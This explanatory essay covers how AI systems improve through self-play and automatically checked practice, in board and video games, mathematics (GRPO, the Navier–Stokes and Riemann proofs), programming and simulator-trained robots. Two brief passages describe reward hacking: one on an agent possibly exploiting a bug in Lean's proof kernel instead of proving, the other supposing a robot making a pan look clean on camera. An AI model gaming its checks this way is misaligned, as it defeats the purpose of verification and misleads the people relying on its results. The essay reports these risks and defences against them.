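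Self-play can also trap a learner in a cycle of strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a learner that faces only its latest copy can keep switching among the three without getting stronger. Video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 have many strategies that beat one another in this way. They also hide much of the map and give players little time to think.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar dealt with the problem by training in a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the league as consisting of main agents, agents that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and agents that looked for weaknesses in the whole league. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, practised partly against its current self and partly against earlier versions. It used no human examples, but its developers added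 rewards for useful events during the game, because a win or loss at the end gave little guidance.

Both programs beat top players. But Brown and Sandholm noted in the summer of 2019 that people had learned to beat both after playing against them more. They suggested this might be because the training methods didn't guarantee a strategy that nobody could exploit.

### Stratego and Generals.io

For years, AI failed to surpass people at the classical board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, and the methods used for poker become impractical with so much hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts cost millions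 of dollars without producing superhuman play.

The program Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learns through self-play, making large changes to its strategy at first and much smaller ones later. A penalty on extreme strategies, which also weakens over time, keeps it from cycling through the same ones. A second network is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its options under each and uses the results to adjust its choice.

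Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated player in Stratego's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The format favoured Niemeijer, who could study the program between games while the program couldn't adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played it 40 times and won twice. It also won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a faster version of the game. Related programs set new records in the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu, but only in comparison with other programs.

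Straka and colleagues reached a similar result in Generals.io, a real-time online war game. Two players move armies every half second on a mostly hidden map, and each tries to capture the other's base. The agent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it trained only against its current self, without a league. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

At first the agent hardly ever won by accident, so it had little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. To protect it from forgetting, they used the average of its parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stages, this averaged version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one.

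The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another who shared the highest human rating. The second result is less certain, since an equally skilled player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. Generals.io has only several thousand active players, so its best players come from a much smaller pool than chess champions do.

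Sokota and colleagues thought Stratego might have been the only classical game in which such expensive projects had failed to beat people. Now that Ataraxos has succeeded at Stratego, people's remaining advantages are more likely to be in games that have attracted less effort, or in versions with more players. Straka and colleagues, for example, tested their agent only in one-on-one games and left team play and free-for-all for later work.

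### Why games suit self-play

Exact rules let a program work out the consequences of a move without making it in the real world. AlphaGo Zero's search depends on this because each of its 1,600 simulations has to compute the resulting board. Tesauro noted in 1995 that his method would be hard to apply to financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of past data. Sokota and colleagues set the same condition for their own method, recommending it for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

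When a game has a clear outcome, nobody has to judge the attempts. Even Go needed a small change to its scoring, because the rules people use don't give a definite result if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled. AlphaGo Zero practised with a stricter rule that a program can apply to any final position.

Restarting a game takes almost no time or computation, and a program can restart from any position as easily as from the beginning. Developers can also change the starting setup, as Straka and colleagues did when they moved the bases closer together.

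Finally, the opponent improves along with the learner. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion, or from playing only other beginners after the first few lessons. A copy of the learner is always about equally strong, so wins and losses stay roughly balanced. This avoids the problem of the eight failed bug fixes in the first section. A bug or a theorem doesn't get harder as the solver improves, so developers have to keep finding problems at the right level.

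## Mathematics and programming: practice against automatic checks

A language model can practise mathematics by solving problems while a program checks each answer, though it has no opponent that improves alongside it. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Mathematics shares with Go the feature that mattered most for practice, which is that a program can often score the result. An essay in Boston Review describes a weaker argument that circulates among mathematicians, that AI will master mathematics because it mastered Go and both are games.

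### Scoring answers against a group

Practice follows the loop described in the first section. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, and puts the final result of each in a marked place. An automatic check then compares each result with the known correct one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, regardless of the reasoning.

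Training then moves the model towards the answers that did better than the group's average. The usual formula comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its central step, which *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, turns the reward r of each answer into a number called its advantage:

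A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each incorrect answer gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The training program then adjusts the probability of each answer's words in proportion to these numbers.

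The bug-fixing example in the first section used only the difference from the average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to whichever result is rare:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns as little from a group of eight successes as from a group of eight failures, so very easy problems waste as much computing as very hard ones. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, about 92% of groups will contain only successes.

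The formula is also crude, because every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake halfway through but still reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many problems this mostly averages out, since mistakes lead to wrong results more often than to right ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that useful habits of reasoning appear in such training without anyone programming them. It attributes part of the method's success to the choice of subjects that have good checks.

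### Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four exact checks: answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers. They differ a lot in which errors they miss. An answer checker accepts a correct answer even if it came from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the computer, confirms little more than that the program is well formed.

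Unit tests check a program only on the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 7, 5] and [2, 9]. A program that always returns the second number passes both. More tests would catch this fault, but no finite set can cover every list.

A proof checker leaves far less room for error. In a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small trusted program, the kernel, must approve every Lean proof. This check doesn't require understanding the proof, so the kernel can check an argument that no person has understood.

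People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. The kernel may also contain bugs. Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might reward hack by exploiting one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He has not yet seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. His remedy was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

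### From olympiad medals to open problems

AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and both DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal results in 2025. The olympiad is a contest for gifted school students, and its problems have known solutions that take a strong contestant an hour or two. According to Lean's timeline, a Lean proof written largely by AI settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in October 2025.

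That year DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also worked on open questions. A language model proposes programs that construct a mathematical object, a check scores the objects, and the best programs become the starting point for new proposals. The model doesn't change, so AlphaEvolve gets its results from search and not from further practice. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert might have reached any single one of these results in a few months, but no one person is an expert in all the fields involved.

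### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers it by showing that a fluid starting at rest can break down in this way even if the outside force on it stays smooth.

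OpenAI began setting agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, its staff told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

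The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

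Practice contributed to the model's abilities, but how much is hard to measure. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training and switched to a further-trained version during the project. It reports a step change in the model's abilities, but it has published no comparison with an older model on the same problem, and it does not divide the improvement between reinforcement learning and other training. The model didn't learn this proof by being scored against an answer key, because nobody had the answer, so anything it gained from practice came from other problems.

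Scale and search contributed a great deal. If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work. The Euler problem took about 5,000 agent-hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes company executives who put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

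People mostly managed the agents. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result suggested a way to approach the harder problem, and concentrated the agents on it. They don't appear to have supplied the mathematical ideas, though the agents could draw on earlier mathematicians' work in a stored copy of the internet.

Some of the ideas may have had a more specific human source. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after becoming aware of their method. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it recognises their priority on a different version of the Euler problem. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to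 improve its models, but can't rule it out. If that happened, some of the skill that seems to come from practice would have come from the two mathematicians' insights.

### The Riemann hypothesis: one mathematician and Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the prime numbers stay as close to their expected frequency as mathematicians had hoped. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but drew on earlier human research to raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

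On November 20 Alpöge released a complete proof he had found while working with Claude. His role was quite different from that of OpenAI's staff. He had been preparing for this problem since his student days, and he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting for combining them. Claude then supplied much of the technical work in areas he knew less well. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has repeated the effort with a less expert partner, so how much he contributed to the result is as uncertain as how much practice contributed to OpenAI's.

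The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, and a person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Within a day, the volunteers who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

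1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them, including con-leche, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

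Only the first ground depends on people judging the mathematics, and they have to judge just one short statement that existed before the proof. People in few other fields could check so much machine work with so little reading.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This goes further than the evidence, because mathematics combines an exact check with attempts that need only computing, and many testable tasks lack one or the other. He also says the result was hard to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem, which is better supported because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. Only a week before the result, forecasters had expected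 a solution in 2035.

### Programming

Programming contests suit this kind of training almost as well as mathematics does, because each problem comes with hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and a Google DeepMind system solved 10.

Paid programming tasks take longer and have less exact goals. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026.

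The two great proofs of 2026 are also evidence about long software tasks, because a Lean proof is a computer program. GPT-6 Astra turned the Navier–Stokes argument into working code in 17 hours, and the Riemann proof is larger than most commercial software. But in both cases the theorem's statement was a complete specification, so any code that compiled and proved it was good enough, however ugly. A company's accounting system has no such specification, and people will discover some of its requirements only when the software does something they dislike. Somebody also has to be able to modify the code five years later.

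In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that a model may write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times as productive, because progress stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and a model makes it a hundred times faster, the project still takes 60.4% of the original time, so the team becomes only about 1.7 times as productive.

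Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra considers it possible but unlikely that AI will become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, yet remain persistently worse at real work. His reason is that researchers already see skills from reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks.

### New abilities or better reliability

How far such skills carry over depends partly on what this training does to a model. It may mainly make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or it may add new abilities. To test this, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning. They measure the share of problems each model solves in one attempt (pass@1) and the share it solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k).

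An invented example shows why the two measures can disagree:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, at least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model reliable at A, so it does far better than the base model when each gets a single attempt. But the training also stopped it from occasionally solving B. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B.

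Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger batch of attempts. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. With 16 attempts, of which two are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggested that the trained models mostly produce solutions the base models could already find. Other studies found the opposite. Researchers at Nvidia, for instance, trained a small model for unusually long on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed at in every attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews both groups of studies and agrees with the second. It argues that training makes a model better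 at small sub-tasks it can already do, and that the model then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would give it less than a 1% chance of solving the problem. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at each step, yet it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability.

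In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the particular choices that produce the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model also began nearly every answer with "Alright", wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3, and produced answers twice as long as before.

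The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens raised success to 18.4%, a gain equal to 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright" raised success to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements.

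The result supports the view that the base model already has most of the knowledge it needs. But borrowing even 4% of tokens can make a large difference, since each one affects everything that follows. A chess player who could ask a grandmaster for one move in 25, and knew when to ask, would also play much better. Training also did more than make the base model's most likely answers more frequent. When Zhang and colleagues used a sampling method that does this directly, it helped a little on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

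Their comparisons over many attempts are also mixed. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 30.0% and the trained model 40.0%, a lead of a third, down from nearly double. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% and the trained model only 61.4%, apparently because training had made some solutions less likely. These results come from a small model with a limit on the length of its answers, and the largest models may behave differently.

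The test has a weakness on problems like these. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Success at large k can therefore depend a good deal on luck, which favours whichever model gives more varied answers. Proof problems avoid this, because a lucky guess won't pass Lean's checks. The test is also meaningless without a limit on k, since any model that gives every possible text some small probability would eventually write out every proof.

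For most users, the value of a model that tries many approaches depends on whether they can check its answers. A team with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. A person who asks for medical advice gets one answer and can't easily check it. For that person, a model that is right 90% of the time is much more useful than one that is right 10% of the time, whether or not researchers call the difference a new ability.

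### The Fields medallists' objection

On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

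A famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could solve it only by finding new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and put into textbooks. A machine can produce the solution without any of this happening. The declaration also criticizes rushed announcements that fail to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and warns that a flood of true-or-false results could damage the field. It adds that mathematicians often choose problems to develop their students' skills, so a problem is useful even before it is solved.

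Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, gives an example of that use in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. He failed, but he discovered a pattern while looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 have differences 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences of those are 6, 12, 18, and the next differences are all 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Fourth powers end in the same way at 24, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A finished proof from a machine would have settled the question without teaching him any of this.

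The Riemann proof shows that mathematicians can prove a result without understanding it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, days after the certification, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the value of such results in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never fully absorbed, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages across decades of papers. In his view, formally checked machine proofs give mathematicians more to build on, and people can decide afterwards which ones are worth understanding. The Riemann hypothesis strongly supports this argument. Number theorists had proved many results that assume the hypothesis, and those results are now established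 whether or not anyone can follow its proof.

In the same publication, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists are wrong to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing results when universities and journals have rewarded this for decades. He also questions the assumption that AI will excel at proving theorems but remain weak at the rest of mathematics.

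The declaration and its critics largely agree that machines can now do what mathematicians won prizes for. Explaining a proof or choosing a question worth asking is different, because no program can score an explanation the way Lean scores a proof. A model could still learn to explain well, but only from weaker feedback or by carrying the skill over from proving.

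## Physical skills: practice in a simulator

Developers let robots practise mostly in a simulator, then move the finished policy to the real machine, because physical practice is slow and wears out motors. A table tennis robot that hit one ball every second, day and night, would need about 17 months to hit 44 million balls, and somebody would have to keep sending them. AlphaZero played that many practice games of chess in nine hours. After training mostly in simulation, a robot has beaten professional table tennis players and drones have beaten champion pilots in races. Both sports are easier to simulate than most physical work, so these wins are only a partial guide to how well robots will do in kitchens and factories.

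### Ace and its twelve cameras

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is an arm with six rotating joints on a base that slides in two directions. In a high-level game, a ball can fly at more than 20 metres a second and spin about 160 times a second (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*). The spin bends the ball's path and changes how it bounces, so a player who misreads it may well miss the table.

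Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Three others, which are event cameras, measure its spin by tracking the logo printed on it, through telephoto lenses and mirrors that turn to follow the ball. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so fast movement blurs their pictures much less than those of ordinary cameras.

### Practice on single shots

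Each attempt in Ace's training is a single shot. The simulator launches a ball towards the robot, and the attempt ends when the robot hits it, misses it or is about to collide with itself or the table. Every 32 milliseconds, the policy sets the position and speed each joint should reach 32 milliseconds later. The reward depends on whether the robot missed the ball, hit it without getting it back on the table, or returned it. A return gets a higher reward if it has the qualities the developers want from that policy, such as heavy topspin or a particular landing spot. A shot involves at most a few dozen decisions, so it is fairly easy to work out which ones mattered.

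Training also uses a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward each of the policy's choices will bring. The training program then adjusts the policy to favor choices with high predicted reward. In the simulator, the critic receives the ball's exact position and spin, while the policy receives only a series of noisy, delayed measurements like those from the real cameras.

Two balls can look the same to the cameras even though one has more topspin, so the same swing may return one ball and send the other too long. A critic given only the camera measurements would have to treat the difference in outcome as random, but one given the true spin can score each swing accurately. The policy is trained without the true spin because it won't have that information in a real match. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

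Dürr and colleagues rewarded Ace in training for good returns rather than for winning points, because whether a shot wins the point depends on what the opponent does next, and they had no accurate simulation of a human player. During matches, a separate program decided which kind of return to attempt. Rewarding good returns may have shaped how Ace plays. People won points with shots that were faster and had more spin than their usual ones. Ace's winning shots were much like its other returns, which suggests that it won mainly by getting the ball back consistently.

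### Elite players in April 2025

Dürr and colleagues tested Ace in April 2025 against seven players under official rules, except that the first to 11 points always won the game. Five were elite amateurs who trained about 20 hours a week, and Ace won three of its five matches against them. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one of the seven games in those matches.

The paper reports that all seven were facing Ace for the first time, but Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, lists one of the April players, Mizuki Akagawa, as having faced it before. Earlier experience would probably have helped her rather than Ace, so the discrepancy doesn't make the robot's record look better than it was.

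### Professionals in 2026

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of 24 best-of-three matches Ace played against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Seven of the eight lost at least one match.

| Player | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
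| Hirano (women) | 5 | 31 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Kihara (women) | 13 | 26 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi (women) | 32 | None | 5 of 6 | No |
| Nagao (women) | 195 | None | 3 of 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki (men) | 99 | None | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano (men) | 179 | 193 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Igarashi (men) | 211 | 223 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono (men) | 296 | 357 | 0 of 3 | No |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, winning 13 of 14 against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Sony AI describes the seven players Ace beat as ranked professionals, though three of them no longer had a world ranking in April 2026.

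Fourteen of the matches were internal tests without external umpires. The robot won 10 of those 14 and 7 of the 10 with external umpires, so their absence doesn't seem to have inflated its results, though the opponents were different.

Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her estimate for the women's ranking is plausible, but the one for the men's looks generous, since Ace lost all three matches to the men's number 357. Ace hadn't beaten anyone in the current top 25 of either ranking, so these results don't show that it is superhuman.

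Hirano also found Ace hard to play because she couldn't read its mood or guess what it expected. This disadvantage might fade with practice. Shiomi, the only player in the table who came back for a second session, won one of four matches in the first and lost both matches in the second three weeks later, though Ace may also have improved in between.

### What changed between the two tests

Sony AI made many changes at once, so the results don't show which mattered most. The critic became about eight times as large and the policy about twice as large, at 4.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model. One policy with nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin, replaced separate policies. A new reward taught the robot to move early towards where it would hit the ball.

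The robot also lost more than 4 kilograms and gained stronger motors in two joints. Its delay in detecting the ball fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

The team also updated the simulator with data from real matches. The first version of Ace had practised against shots from beginners, coaches and elite players, as well as artificial ones. To practise against professional shots, it needed recordings of professionals, which the team could get only by arranging matches with stronger players. Simulated attempts are easy to generate, but a simulator may need new real data at each level of skill, and a faster computer can't produce that data.

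### What the cameras and reaction time mean for the comparison

Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to turn camera input into movement, while elite players take about 230. A ball flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 metres in an elite player's, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. People therefore have to start moving before they have seen much of the shot, using clues such as the opponent's posture, while Ace can usually wait. In April 2025, Ace began to change its swing 49 milliseconds after a ball clipped the net.

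Ace's cameras also cover the court from every side. To measure how much the spin cameras helped, Dürr and colleagues replayed the April shots in a partly simulated test. Policies trained without spin measurements returned significantly fewer balls, though still more than 65%. In 2026 Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but couldn't match their heaviest spin.

The matches show that a machine with senses unlike a person's can beat many professionals. That is enough for a player looking for a training partner, and Hirano thought top players would want to practise with Ace. The matches don't show that Ace gained more skill from practice than people do, because its hardware contributed so much. A fairer test of learning would use two cameras at the robot's end of the table and add a delay of about 200 milliseconds.

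Humanoid table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 also relied on outside cameras, with ten around the table and none on the robots themselves, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that a humanoid at the same event traded tennis shots with Zheng, a former champion, and fell on its back while chasing a high ball but got up within seconds. Such exhibitions show progress in balance and movement, but they are weak evidence of competitive strength.

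### Drone racing

The comparison is more even in drone racing, where human pilots steer through goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone. An autonomous drone called Swift first beat champion-level pilots in 2022, in a result published in 2023. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) reports that Swift won several heats and set the fastest time on an indoor track. But Swift used a stereo camera, and its developers had trained part of the system using external motion tracking.

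A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 supplied teams with single-camera drones and banned external tracking. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, reached about 100 kilometres an hour and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached only 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial, so the result depended heavily on the AI team.

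None of the three champions recorded a time in their heat against MonoRace, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. The finishing times are therefore better evidence than the wins. MonoRace finished its two earlier heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the three pilots' best time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds.

A human won the next contest, in January 2026, when the world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the drone flew faster laps but crashed more often, and that it lost the last heat when it clipped a gate. One of its developers said that Kim could recover from a collision but the drone couldn't. Unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could also disrupt its sensors. According to Bernama, the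 drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for the Delft team.

AI is further behind in full-size racing cars. Maher (2026) reported in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that driverless cars were a few seconds slower than human drivers in September.

### The gap between simulator and reality

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator is never exact. Air resistance on a table tennis ball is a simple example. Ace's simulator calculates it as

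drag = ½ · c · ρ · πr² · v²

Here c is the drag coefficient (0.55), ρ is the density of air, r is the radius of the ball and v is its speed. At 20 metres a second the drag is about six times the ball's weight. If the coefficient were wrong by 5%, the simulated ball would be about a centimetre out of place after a tenth of a second. The racket might still reach it, but small errors in spin, bounce and motor response add to this one.

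Developers often deal with this by randomising the simulator. For MonoRace, Bahnam and colleagues varied the strength of the motors, the air resistance and many other properties of the simulated drone, mostly by 40 to 50%. A policy that has to fly all these versions can't rely on the exact value of any property. During MonoRace's fastest lap, some measured forces and motor speeds differed from the standard model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

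The team's more cautious policies were slower but more reliable. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to fly the course and succeeded on 88.4% of its 43 flights. A policy that took about 17 seconds completed five of its seven flights.

Randomisation helps only with what the simulator includes. MonoRace's simulated lap times came close to the real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out some errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

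Ace's developers randomised the measurements as well as the physics. They added noise and delays to the simulated cameras, dropped some readings and slightly disturbed the ball after each bounce. In the replay test, policies trained with a realistic amount of noise did better on average than those trained with none or with much more.

Real data can also correct a simulator directly. Ace's simulator uses a formula to predict how the ball will leave the racket, and a small neural network trained on recorded games adjusts the prediction. The adjustment reduced errors in speed and spin by only 4% on average, so most of the accuracy came from the formula.

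A crash or repair could shift the drone's camera slightly, so the Delft team used real flights to correct the camera angle assumed in the drone's calculations. They flew the course with a safe policy and compared where the gates appeared in the pictures with where the calculations placed them. A program then adjusted the assumed angle until the two agreed, usually to within about a degree.

Flying also revealed a problem that the team had to fix by hand. Sharp turns overloaded the sensor that measures acceleration, and the drone lost track of its position. The team made the software switch to a prediction from a physical model whenever this happened. The 17-second policy completed two of four flights before the change and all three afterwards.

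### Household and factory work

Dürr and colleagues suggest that similar methods could work in manufacturing and service robotics. But a competition ball is always the same size and weight, whereas a kitchen contains wet glasses, soft fruit, tangled cables and bags whose contents shift. A simulator would have to predict how each bends, slips or breaks. Varied surroundings are difficult even in drone racing. Bahnam and colleagues note that their system relies on rectangular gates, while human pilots adapt to other shapes without training.

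Success is also harder to detect. A camera can show whether a ball landed on the table, but it may not show whether a pan is still greasy, a screw is tight or a peach is bruised. People judge these partly by touch. A robot that practised with an unreliable test of success might learn to make the pan look clean on camera without getting it clean, which is a physical form of reward hacking.

Putting away dishes also requires a higher success rate than table tennis. Dürr and colleagues found that Ace returned more than 75% of balls across a wide range of spins, which was enough to compete because its opponents also missed. A robot that put away 75% of the plates and dropped the rest would be useless. Even one that handled each item correctly 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in about a third of 40-item loads. People rarely drop plates, so a robot has much less room to surpass them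 here than in table tennis.

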